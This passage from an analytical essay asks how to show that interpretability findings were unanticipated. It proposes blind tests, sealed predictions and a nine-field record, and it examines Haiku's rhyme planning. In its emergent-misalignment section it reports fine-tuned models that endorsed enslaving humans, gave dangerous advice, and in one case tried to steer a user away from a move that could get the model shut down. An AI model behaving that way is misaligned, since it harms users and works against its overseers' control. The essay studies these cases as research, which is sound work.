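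| Topic first | At the line break it settles what the line will be about, and it looks for a rhyme only in the second half |
| Stored pairs | It has learned which line endings often occur together, so the first ending brings up its usual partner |

The candidates are about equally long and detailed, and the researchers would present them in all 24 possible orders. They would ask only about this couplet, because Haiku may improvise in some other poems, which would make the first foil partly true.

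Suppose planning appeared in 20 of the 200 free answers, but the model gave it an average probability of 40% after seeing the options. As probabilities, these figures correspond to surprisals of 3.3 and 1.3 bits. Reporting only the second would make the finding look much more expected than it was to someone who had to think of the mechanism.

People who haven't heard the result could take the same test, as long as the researchers collect their final free-form answers before showing them the options. Students new to interpretability would be the easiest to find, but their answers would show what newcomers expect rather than what specialists expected in 2024.

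### How a blind test can go wrong

A judge may already know the answer. Wen and colleagues asked their experts whether they had read the ideas in each pair and discarded the three answers, out of 225, that came from people who had read both. They also limited their system's searches to papers from before the cutoff. A test of the rhyming result should likewise turn off web search. Checks for memorised passages give less assurance, because a model can learn a result from a news story or forum discussion without memorising the paper's wording.

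A model may have seen a result published after its stated cutoff, because later stages of training may use more recent examples. Testing the rhyming result on GPT-4.1 carries this risk because, although its cutoff is June 2024, OpenAI released it in April 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic published the finding. An older model with downloadable weights avoids the risk, though it may be less capable.

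The wording of foils can give the answer away. If an altered abstract says that activity increased but then refers to "this decrease", a judge can spot the error without knowing any neuroscience. Luo and colleagues told GPT-4 to change every later phrase that would reveal the original result, and to avoid changes that might also be true of the experiment. For the rhyming test, researchers could show some judges the four mechanisms without describing the couplet or the question. These judges might still favour planning because they think it generally plausible, but it shouldn't stand out for having extra detail or more careful wording.

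The people who write the test know the result, which can unconsciously affect their wording. They might describe the line break in detail because they know it matters, or give planning a better explanation than the foils. Wong and Townsend both found that explanations make even false findings more believable, so either all the options should have equally good explanations or none should have one. It is better to take the foils from a list of possible mechanisms written by someone who doesn't know the result. If that person lists planning unprompted, this is evidence that people could have thought of it.

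The same problem affects any background reading the model receives. Sehwag and colleagues found that background knowledge chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points, while background the models wrote themselves often lowered it. Someone preparing a reading list for the rhyming test would be tempted to include *Anticipation in LLMs* and leave out dozens of papers that don't mention rhyme. The list should follow a rule that doesn't depend on the result, such as the 50 most-cited interpretability papers from before October 2024.

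Even a well-designed test of a model doesn't directly measure what specialists believed. To check how well a model's answers match theirs, researchers could ask it questions that specialists answered before the results were known, using only results published after the model's training cutoff. If the model gave high probabilities to the same outcomes as the specialists, a low probability for the rhyming result would be reasonable evidence that the result surprised specialists too. If the match were as weak as on BrainBench, the test would show little more than how predictable the result was for that model.

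## A case where the evidence conflicts: emergent misalignment

Before announcing its finding, the emergent misalignment team asked outsiders what they expected, which researchers with a surprising result rarely do. People still disputed the team's claim that the finding was surprising.

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The resulting model gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, suggested sleeping pills to a bored user and chose leading Nazis as dinner guests. According to an interview with Evans on the podcast AXRP (2025), about 20% of its answers to the team's main questions were malicious, as were about 6% of its answers to a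 set of questions fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never answered this way.

The effect mostly disappeared when the team trained the model on secure code, or on examples where users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, produced some of the same misaligned behavior.

Emergent misalignment is a finding about how models behave, and researchers studied the internal workings behind it only later. But there is better evidence of what people expected in this case than there is for the rhyming result.

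### An accident during another project

The team had trained the insecure-code model for a study of whether models can describe habits they acquire in training. When the researchers asked about its limitations, the model answered that it sometimes wrote vulnerable code. They also asked it to rate its own alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values) from 0 to 100, and it rated itself much lower than the original model did. Betley wondered whether the low rating was accurate and began asking the model open-ended questions.

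Evans told AXRP that they made the discovery "in a way by accident", without a theory leading them to it. He was sceptical at first and suspected that the extra training had broken the model, so the team did a lot of work to rule this out. Researchers had similarly mistaken the "the in context" features for a bug. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes a matching account that Betley gave online the week the paper was released.

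By the time Betley asked about dinner guests, he knew that the model had given itself a bad rating and that models could describe their own habits fairly well, so some wider misbehaviour was a reasonable guess. The team's surprise should therefore be judged by what they expected just before the self-rating, when apparently none of them had thought of the idea. The discovery also fits Merton's definition of an unanticipated observation unusually well, because it was a by-product of a study of a different question.

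### The survey of researchers

Before publishing, the team showed researchers who didn't know the results a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

This is better evidence than the team's own word. Evans soon cited the survey in reply to a reader called Will, who had written that broader misalignment seemed a fairly straightforward consequence of the training. Will accepted that the surveyed researchers had been surprised, but said he disagreed with them.

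Evans's descriptions of the survey leave out most of what a reader would need to judge it. He doesn't give the number of respondents, how the team chose them, the exact questions, the rating scale, or the false results and their scores. In his announcement, he called the respondents AI safety researchers, while on the podcast he mentioned both AI researchers and safety researchers. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he called it "a little survey".

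If nine out of ten respondents had been surprised, the 95% interval for the share of similar researchers who would be surprised would be about 56% to nearly 100%. With 90 out of 100, it would be about 82% to 95%. The scores for the false results used as decoys matter even more, because they provide the baseline. Like the closed questions about the maze network, the survey can't show that nobody had thought of the real results.

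Other writers have repeated the survey's conclusion without these caveats. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reported it as a sign of how unexpected the results were. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, described it as showing an alarming gap in researchers' understanding of alignment. These statements all rest on the same survey, so they add no new evidence.

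Reactions from the week of release are separate evidence, although they came after the result. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't have predicted it. A commentator called Teortaxes had expected the training to make the model less capable in general and more inclined to volunteer hacking when asked about code. Teortaxes's wrong guess is more informative than Yudkowsky's statement because it is specific.

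### An earlier experiment that came close

*Nature* later published the work as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The paper's supplement states that, to the authors' knowledge, "no one has predicted this type of behavior before". This claim is stronger than the survey can support, and a forum post from ten months before the team's first announcement casts doubt on it.

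In April 2024, Sam Svenningsen posted *Inducing Unprompted Misalignment in LLMs*, which describes fine-tuning GPT-4 on only 10 to 20 coding examples. In some versions, up to half of the examples contained deliberate vulnerabilities. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved on prompts unrelated to code. When a user mentioned possibly working at Google instead of OpenAI, one model wrote that it aimed to talk the user out of it because the move could lead to the model being turned off. The post concludes that hacking "generalizes to bad behavior in other domains".

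Svenningsen's training examples gave a reason to write bad or malicious code, which the model repeated in its written reasoning before answering, whereas Betley's examples gave no reason. Svenningsen's test prompts also often gave the model something to gain or lose, while Betley's main questions were neutral. Svenningsen put the rate of misbehaviour on non-coding prompts at 10–20%, but had not evaluated responses to those prompts in detail and asked readers to treat the result as a demonstration. Some models trained only on good examples also refused tasks or deliberately gave poor answers, so the vulnerabilities can't have caused all the misbehaviour.

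Even so, the post clearly states that training a model to write harmful code can make it behave badly elsewhere. A prior-art search would count it as stating the phenomenon at that level of generality. The supplement's phrase "this type of behavior" is broad enough to cover Svenningsen's result, so the claim needs narrowing. It is easier to defend if it refers only to training on unexplained insecure code that leads to open malice in reply to neutral questions.

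Evans also told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't really aware of any theory or conceptual argument that predicted the result. An older idea, the "Waluigi effect", named after a Nintendo villain, comes fairly close. It suggests that training a model to play a good character makes it easier to bring out that character's evil opposite. The Decoder mentions the idea but adds that nobody had demonstrated it in this setting. The Waluigi effect implies that a model might flip from good to evil, but it doesn't specify that a few thousand pieces of bad code would be enough.

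### The referee who was not surprised

*Nature* published a review file for Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, containing the referees' reports and the authors' replies. One referee found it very surprising that a model could go from insecure code to hatred of humans, because the two seem so different. Another argued that earlier work had made the result unsurprising.

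The earlier work, a 2024 paper by Arditi and co-authors, found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. A direction is a fixed pattern that researchers can add or remove, as Turner's team did when it subtracted its cheese vector. Removing the refusal direction made models less able to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The referee reasoned that training on a narrow dataset could therefore make a model unlearn refusal in every subject. On this view, the scientific value of the emergent misalignment paper seemed to rest entirely on its being a "surprise discovery".

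Betley and his co-authors replied that complying with harmful requests is different from volunteering harm. A model that has lost the ability to refuse will explain how to build a bomb if a user asks, but the insecure-code model recommended dangerous things to users who had asked for nothing harmful.

One fair test of the referee's argument is what someone who accepted it in 2024 would have predicted. If training on insecure code mainly removes refusal, the model should start helping with harmful requests but still answer innocent questions normally. The team had compared its model with a jailbroken version of GPT-4o, trained to comply with harmful requests. Evans said that the jailbroken model rarely gave malicious answers to the open-ended questions. The insecure-code model gave many more, but complied with harmful requests much less often. Someone who accepted the referee's argument would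 therefore have predicted the jailbroken model's behaviour, but not the insecure-code model's, which is what needed explaining.

The difference between the two models on open-ended questions is open to dispute. A commenter on Ed and Anna's post wrote that on the questions fixed in advance, the insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave malicious answers 5.7% of the time and the jailbroken version 5.2%. If these figures are right, the difference depends heavily on the eight main questions, which the team selected. The two models would still differ in how often they comply with harmful requests, which is enough to show that the insecure-code model hadn't simply lost its ability to refuse.

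There is also no sign that anyone drew the referee's inference before the result, and neither the referee nor thezvi pointed to anyone who had. thezvi discussed the same paper in the week of release and called it the one plausible candidate for having anticipated the finding. He decided that it hadn't, because praise for Hitler and Stalin doesn't follow from a result about refusal.

The referee didn't make the argument at first either. The referee's first report called the observation novel and described it as an "unexpected generalisation effect". It mentioned the refusal direction only in asking what happens inside the model. The claim that this direction made the result unsurprising appeared in the second report, after the authors had replied with a summary of later research. Hindsight bias could produce this change, although the referee may simply have thought harder about the earlier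 paper. ("Unexpected" may also have meant only that the effect was unintended.)

A stronger version of the objection would argue by analogy that if one direction controls refusal on every subject, another might control malice on every subject. Later studies did find directions that researchers could use to increase or reduce emergent misalignment. A specialist who knew the 2024 paper therefore had some reason to consider the result more likely. But the analogy goes a step beyond the paper, so the paper at most implied the finding.

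The referee also wrote that earlier findings could easily explain the effect. Explaining a result is usually easier than predicting it, and the control experiments help to separate the two. Anyone who thought the main result obvious should also have been able to predict that training on the same code would do little damage if the users had asked for it for a class. Evans made a similar point to Will when he said that a good theory would have to explain most of the paper's findings, not just the main one.

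### Odd generalisation in general, and this result

A forum commenter raised a different objection, that emergent misalignment was the kind of thing he would have predicted five years earlier "as a reference class". He said he had always assumed that training would generalise in many strange ways and that developers wouldn't get what they wanted. He was recalling this expectation and cited no dated prediction, but the general worry was public by 2022, when researchers were writing about goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

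He said he might have predicted something quite different, such as a model interfering with its own reward signal, following a strange moral principle that people don't understand, or trying very hard to predict the next word. Another commenter replied that emergent misalignment was informative because the models behaved like cartoon villains, which people recognise at once, rather than in these strange ways.

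The commenter's claim and the survey are compatible because they concern different grains. Let $A$ be the statement that narrow training will generalise in some odd and unwanted way, and $B$ the statement that it will produce this particular kind of villain. The surprisal of both together is

$$-\log_2 P(A \text{ and } B) = -\log_2 P(A) - \log_2 P(B \mid A) .$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the commenter would have given $A$ a probability of 95% and, if $A$ was true, given $B$ a probability of 2%. $A$ then contributes 0.07 bits of surprise and $B$ contributes 5.6 bits. He could truthfully say that he expected something of this kind and still have been very surprised by what happened.

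Two reactions quoted by thezvi show the same split. Colin Fraser wrote that he had predicted the result and was still surprised. According to thezvi, Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others unpredictably. Roon, another commentator, said that emergent misalignment didn't surprise him but that the extent of the generalisation from bad code did.

| Description of the finding | Signs that people expected it | Signs that they did not |
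|---|---|---|
| Training can generalise in odd and unwanted ways | Work on goal misgeneralisation; the forum commenter's recollection | None |
| Training on harmful code can cause bad behaviour in other areas | Svenningsen's experiment; the Waluigi effect, by implication | Teortaxes's narrower expectation |
| Unexplained insecure code causes open malice in reply to neutral questions | The refusal direction, by a distant analogy | The survey; Yudkowsky's reaction |

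The last description is the right one for judging the paper, because the paper's main claim concerns undisclosed insecure code and unrelated questions. At that level of detail, the evidence favours the authors. Most specialists probably didn't expect the result, although we can't say how unlikely they thought it was without the survey's figures. The commenter is more convincing about the wider lesson, and anyone who uses the paper to argue that strange generalisation surprised the whole field is claiming too much.

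### The persona features

The later studies of the models' internals have to pass the same test separately. In a 2025 study from OpenAI, Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features responsible for emergent misalignment. In their replies to the referees, Betley and colleagues list the five features that had the strongest effect when Wang and colleagues steered the model with them. One is a "toxic persona" feature associated with toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships. The other four involve sarcasm or satire, including sarcastic bad advice and descriptions of what not to do.

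People had anticipated the persona explanation in broad terms. In the week the original result came out, the AI researcher Anders Sandberg suggested the model was playing a persona that fitted its new training. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked whether the model was choosing the most salient persona consistent with the data. A researcher could have started from either remark, collected examples of villainous characters and trained a probe for them.

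Neither remark mentions sarcasm, which is a better candidate for a finding that only an open-ended search would have turned up. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by asking people who knew about emergent misalignment, but not about the features, to list what they expected to see inside the model.

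## What a credible record would contain

"Emergent Misalignment" surveyed outsiders but gave few details. The study of Haiku's rhymes described a wrong guess that the researchers had not written down beforehand, and the maze network study recorded predictions but left most of them unpublished. These gaps are hard to fill now but would have taken little effort to avoid at the time. A record with the same fields for every finding would remind researchers what to save. No interpretability group seems to keep one, so what follows is a proposal.

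### Nine fields and when to fill them in

A team would complete the record for any finding that it wants to call unanticipated.

1. The finding, described at a coarse, a middle and a fine grain. The authors mark the grain at which they claim the finding matters, so that nobody can switch to a broader or narrower description when someone challenges it.

2. The reference group and the date. A reader can check the claim that nobody on a team expected a result as of 1 December, but not the claim that it was "unexpected".

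3. The team's own hypotheses, sealed before the first result, with a probability for each and a catch-all. This list shows whether the team had discounted the result or never conceived of it, which its members can't reliably remember later.

4. Open-ended forecasts from outsiders. A team can speak only for itself, and it may gain from looking surprised. The outsiders can write their forecasts after the team has its result, as long as they haven't heard about it.

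5. The log of the prior-art search, including the queries that found nothing. Without it, a reader can't tell a thorough search from a quick one.

6. The method that first showed the result, and the cheapest method known to show it. Teams often use several tools and then credit the most impressive one. The first hint of emergent misalignment came from asking a model to rate itself, so no interpretability tool can take credit for that discovery.

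7. Causal tests and independent replications, including those that failed. Results that informed people thought unlikely are more often false, so they need more confirmation.

8. Every analysis the team ran with the method, including the unsurprising ones. Otherwise nobody can work out how often the method produces a surprise.

9. The verdict of judges outside the team, with any dissent. The other fields can conflict, and somebody without a stake in the method has to weigh them. If two judges think specialists had discounted the result and a third thinks they expected it, the record should give all three opinions with their reasons.

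The team has to fill in some of these fields before it knows the result. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-stage form for researchers who train predictive models. Before training, the researchers write down their question, data and how they will measure success. After finalizing the model but before testing it, they describe it and report any changes to the plan.

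An interpretability team could work the same way. Its members would seal their hypotheses before opening the first graph and then explore freely. Before running the causal tests, they would write down which features they planned to suppress and what they expected to happen. Lindsey and colleagues did part of this when they named and grouped the features in each graph before measuring the effects of changing them. If they had saved a dated file at that point, readers could confirm the order.

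Choosing the measure of success early matters because different measures can make the same result look strong or weak. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how widely people will share a social media post. A model that predicts only whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be nearly 100% accurate, because few posts are shared that often. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. Someone describing Haiku's rhymes could similarly report either how often planning features appeared or how often adding a planned word changed the ending. The second figure is higher.

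Researchers can fill in a form and still break its rules, however. Hofman and colleagues tried their form with six PhD students, and five saw clear value in it. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test, three described going back to the test data, which would make the final score unreliable unless they reported doing so. Two of the three thought they should be able to keep updating their plans.

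### Counting every analysis

Suppose two teams each publish five surprising findings, but one ran 20 analyses with its method and the other ran 2,000. If they publish nothing else, their records look identical. The table shows what the full count adds.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises published | 5 | 5 |
| Analyses run | 20 | 2,000 |
| Share that gave a surprise | 25% | 0.25% |
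| 95% interval for the true rate | 9% to 49% | 0.08% to 0.58% |
| False surprises expected, if 1 analysis in 400 produces one | 0.05 | 5 |

Method A produces surprises about a hundred times as often as Method B. The last row matters even more. Suppose that one analysis in 400 gives a striking result that is really an artefact, such as a flaw in the dictionary of features. Method B would then produce about five false surprises in 2,000 analyses, so its whole record could consist of mistakes. For Method A, the chance of even one false surprise in 20 analyses is only

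$$1 - \left(\frac{399}{400}\right)^{20} \approx 5\% .$$

Method B could still be the better tool if its analyses take less of a person's time. If each analysis takes a person two hours, Method A needs 8 hours per surprise and Method B needs 800. But if Method B is automatic and a person spends only one minute on each analysis, it needs less than 7 hours per surprise. The record should therefore include the time a person spent on each analysis as well as the number of analyses.

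Selective reporting is common in fields where people have looked for it. In one set of psychology experiments, about 40% of the studies left out at least one experimental condition, and about 70% left out some of the outcomes on their questionnaires. The reported effects were about twice as large as the unreported ones. Readers of those papers could not have known what was missing.

Lindsey and colleagues report what share of their prompts gave useful graphs, but not how many prompts they tried, so a reader can't calculate how often the method surprised them. A simple log would fix this. Whenever somebody opened a new graph, the software would record the prompt and the date, and the researcher would later mark the result as expected, discounted, unconceived or uninformative. The team would have to decide in advance what counts as one analysis, or it could raise its success rate by treating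 ten failed prompts as a single attempt.

Mayner's Goodfire report, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, is a good example of complete reporting on a small scale. He compared ten ways of grouping a network's components and published all ten scores, including the score of the method he had predicted would do best, which did no better than chance.

### Sealing a prediction without revealing it

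A team that wants to keep its hypotheses private while it works can release only their fingerprint. The procedure that calculates the fingerprint is called a hash function, and a common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits. The team publishes

$$c = H(r \,\Vert\, m) ,$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $m$ is the text of the prediction, $r$ is a long random string and the double bar means that the team joins the two together. When the project ends, it publishes $r$ and $m$, and anybody can recalculate the fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find a different text with the same fingerprint.

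The random string $r$ is needed because predictions are easy to guess. Without it, a rival who suspected the text was something like "the model plans its rhymes: 15%" could try a million wordings with every whole-number percentage and compare the fingerprints in minutes on an ordinary computer. If $r$ has 128 random bits, the rival would have about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible strings to try for each wording.

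The team can instead store its predictions in a repository or give them to a third party. Hofman and colleagues describe two such third-party services, OSF and AsPredicted. Both produce a dated copy of a research plan, which the author can publish immediately or keep private until ready.

| Way of sealing | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash | The text existed when the hash appeared and hasn't changed since | How many other hashes the team published |
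| Timestamped repository | The host received the file by a certain date, if the host keeps its own log | Whether the owner deleted other files before making the repository public |
| Trusted third party | Somebody outside the team held the text from a certain date | Whether the third party is reliable, and whether the team registered other predictions elsewhere |

With any of these methods, a team could still seal the predictions "planning", "improvisation" and "stored pairs" in separate files and later reveal only the one that makes it look most surprised or most far-sighted.

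The team can make this harder by linking its predictions in a chain. If $e_k$ is the entry with number $k$, its fingerprint is

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\Vert\, e_k) ,$$

so each fingerprint depends on all the earlier entries. The team publishes the latest one every week. When it opens the chain at the end, it can't leave out or alter an entry without changing every later fingerprint, including those already public. A team could still keep a second chain in secret. The record should therefore include a signed statement that no other predictions exist, which turns a convenient omission into a lie. A registry could help by publishing the number of files each team has sealed and by opening all of them after a fixed delay, such as two years.

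### Registered and exploratory reports

Other fields have tried to stop researchers from choosing what to report after they know the results. In a registered report, researchers send a journal their introduction and methods before collecting data. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as the researchers follow the plan. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that discussions of preregistration often leave it unclear whether anybody reviews the plan. Some people use "preregistration" to mean this full procedure, while others mean only posting a dated plan online.

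In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, which could explain part of the gap, but Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that less selective publication and fewer false positives also account for some of it.

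A dated plan seems to do less without a reviewer. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64% of preregistered psychology publications, compared with 79% of the others, though the preregistered group included some registered reports. The economist Abel Brodeur and his colleagues studied randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. In their summary in the Royal Society's *The promises and pitfalls of preregistration* (2024), they report that preregistration alone did not seem to reduce p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result). Many of the registrations were too vague to limit researchers' later choices. There were signs of less p-hacking when researchers had also registered a detailed analysis plan.

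A team that sealed only the sentence "we expect the model to improvise" would probably gain as little as those economists did from their vague registrations. The team should also write down what an improvising model's graph would look like, which features would count as evidence of planning, and how many poems those features would have to appear in.

Machine learning researchers have experimented with reviewing plans too. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) drew up questions for natural language processing researchers to answer before different kinds of studies, and argued for registered reports. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, a proposal for a workshop at the machine learning conference, argued that researchers often omit negative results because the field rewards only positive ones, so other groups waste time repeating failures.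 The workshop ran in 2020, after a small computer vision trial in 2019, and the organisers then proposed a full cycle of review for 2021. According to NeurIPS, reviewers would judge the authors' arguments and experimental design instead of comparing numerical results.

*NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (PMLR, 2020) collects the papers from the first workshop. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the proposed ideas failed, or compared that number with the failures in ordinary machine learning papers. The workshops therefore show that some researchers will submit plans for review, but not that doing so changed what they reported.

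Registered reports suit studies that test a hypothesis, and much interpretability research doesn't start with one. In 2017, the neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced exploratory reports for studies of open questions. Authors who can say they were exploring have less reason to pretend that they predicted their results. But they could still explore many things and describe only the best few.

An interpretability workshop could combine the two formats. Reviewers would approve a search plan that specifies a method, a model and a rule for choosing 200 prompts. The team would then publish what it found for all 200, even if most of the graphs were uninformative. Readers would get the full count without relying on the team to volunteer it.

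### Logs from AI agents

AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and decide what to do next, now carry out some experiments. They could make a full record much easier to keep. Software can save every command an agent runs, with the time and the output, so counting the analyses takes no extra work. An agent can also write a forecast before each of 2,000 analyses, which few people would have the patience to do. AutoDiscovery already has its model estimate how likely a hypothesis is before testing it.

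The software should withhold each result until it has saved the forecast, because a dated forecast proves little if the agent can open the results file first. Adding each log entry to a hash chain would also stop anyone from deleting the dull analyses later.

The main weakness of a complete log is that it covers only one run. A researcher could start the agent ten times, keep the log with the most impressive discoveries and delete the rest. The computing service that runs the agent could help prevent this by numbering the runs and publishing the total. People also discuss ideas away from the computer, so a log won't show that a researcher suggested planning to the agent because a colleague had mentioned it over lunch.

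A log should count as evidence of what an agent did, but not of its reasons. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but the attribution graph showed a different method. An agent's explanation of why it ran an experiment, or of what surprised it, could also be plausible but wrong. Even a sincere forecast from an agent shows only what that model expected, so it doesn't replace forecasts from specialists.

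### A scale for the evidence

Few findings will have a complete record, so readers need a way to compare incomplete ones. A simple scale could have five grades.

| Grade | Evidence that the finding was unanticipated |
|---|---|
| 1 | The authors say so afterwards |
| 2 | The authors also describe a specific expectation that failed |
| 3 | Something besides the authors' memory supports them, such as a dated note, a clean literature search or a blind test |
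| 4 | Sealed hypotheses and a clean literature search agree |
| 5 | Sealed hypotheses, outside forecasts and a clean literature search agree |

A literature search is clean if it finds no earlier statement of the result. If the authors say specialists had discounted the result, the search is also clean if it shows that those who mentioned the idea mostly doubted it.

Each grade applies to one grain and one reference group, so a finding can have several grades. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the surprise. If a team seals a probability of 30% for a result that turns out to be true, its record could earn a grade of 5, but the surprisal would be only 1.7 bits. The record should give both figures.

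A low grade means there is little evidence either way. If a search finds a confident earlier prediction at the level of detail being graded, the entry should be marked "contradicted" instead. The claim that emergent misalignment was a surprise would get a 3 under the finding's narrowest description, because the team surveyed outsiders. It would be marked "contradicted" under the broadest description, which is that training can generalise in odd and unwanted ways.

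### An entry for the rhyming result

The public evidence about Haiku's rhymes fills some of the nine fields.

| Field | What the public evidence contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finding at three grains | Language models plan; Haiku picks a rhyme before writing the line; several candidate rhymes are active at the line break | Filled, but the authors don't say which grain surprised them |
| Reference group and date | The team, at some point between October 2024 and March 2025 | Partly filled |
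| Sealed hypotheses | None; the authors named improvisation afterwards, without a probability | Blank |
| Outsiders' forecasts | None | Blank |
| Prior-art search | A list of related research, with no queries | Partly filled |
| First method | An attribution graph for the word "rabbit" | Filled, on the authors' word |
| Causal tests and replication | Suppressing and adding features in Haiku; a later study of other models | Filled for the tests, partly for replication |
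| All analyses | Planning features in about half of the poems, with no total | Mostly blank |
| Outside verdict | Informal comments from readers | Blank |

The replication field needs more explanation. According to *What's the plan?*, outsiders can't reproduce the original result, because Haiku is a closed model and the method is complicated. The study looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a much simpler method. The researchers collected one group of first lines that rhymed with, say, "sick" and another that rhymed with "pain". For each group, they averaged the model's activity at the end of the lines. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

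They also tested whether the earlier words of the second line prepared for the rhyme. They removed the first line, which set the rhyme, and the last word of the second, then had each model supply the missing word. All the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance.

This is good support for the middle-grain finding but weaker support for the fine-grained one. Changing the activity on the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but changing it at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so not every model stores its plan at the line break. A Callum McDougall is an author of both papers, so the replication may not be completely independent.

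The field for the first method should also list the simple method, which needs no dictionary of features and requires the least work of any known way to show the result. But the researchers who used it already knew from Haiku to look at the end of the first line, so their study doesn't prove that somebody would have found planning just as easily without the graph.

At the coarse grain, Wu and colleagues' earlier suggestion that larger language models plan contradicts the claim of surprise. At the middle grain, the result gets a 2 as something the team had discounted, because they described the specific circuit they expected instead. The forum post about the angry turtle contradicts the claim that nobody had conceived of it. At the fine grain, the result gets a 3 because searches have found no earlier description of several candidate rhymes at the line break, but the 3 is weak because few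 people had studied verse and the team hasn't said what they expected there.

The team could still improve this entry. If a member has a dated message predicting two parallel paths, publishing it would raise the middle grade to 3. Records of which graphs the researchers opened, if they still exist, could provide the missing total.

### Objections

Exploratory studies can register predictions too, though some researchers will reply that they have no hypotheses to register. Researchers usually know which behaviour they are going to study before they look inside a model, and can spend a few minutes guessing how it works. The rhyming team had such a guess. When researchers train a sparse autoencoder without a particular behaviour in mind, they can instead list 20 features they expect to find and estimate how many of the most active features will match the list. These forecasts don't restrict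 what the team does next. A team with no idea what to expect can put 90% on the catch-all, which is also worth recording.

A team could also make a result look more surprising by recording a lower probability than it believes. If its members think planning has a 40% chance but write down 10%, and planning turns out to be right, the surprisal appears to be 3.3 bits instead of 1.3. This is almost impossible to detect in a single forecast, but it becomes obvious if the team does it often. If the team gives 20 results a 10% chance each, about two should come true, but about eight would if the real chances were 40%. Assuming the results are independent, an honest and well-calibrated team would get eight or more only about once in 2,400 such sets.

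Most teams won't publish 20 comparable forecasts for years, so outsiders' forecasts are the better safeguard for now. If the team gave planning a 10% chance but half of the outsiders suggested it unprompted, readers would know that either the team's forecast was insincere or the team didn't know what others in the field expected. Either way, readers shouldn't credit the method with a discovery that surprised the field.

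Laboratories have legitimate reasons to keep some work secret, such as protecting an unreleased model. They can still publish a hash of a prediction without revealing it, then release the file when they announce the finding. Outside judges can sign confidentiality agreements, although readers then have to trust them without seeing all the evidence. The total number of prompts a team tried has little commercial value and would be easy to release. Some fields will still stay blank, especially independent replication on a closed model. A laboratory that leaves fields blank should accept a lower grade, because readers can't give credit for evidence they haven't seen.

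Keeping the record also takes time, perhaps about 24 hours of work for one finding. Five team members might each spend ten minutes writing down hypotheses before opening a graph, and twenty outsiders might each spend 15 minutes on forecasts. A careful literature search might take 12 hours, and three judges might need two hours each. This is a lot for a minor result, but reasonable for one that a laboratory will use to argue for an expensive method.

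The team only has to write down its own hypotheses before seeing the result, so it can leave the other 23 hours of work until it knows a finding is worth the effort. Writing hypotheses for 2,000 analyses would take too long, even at ten minutes each. The team could instead choose 50 at random beforehand and write forecasts only for those, while the software counts the rest.
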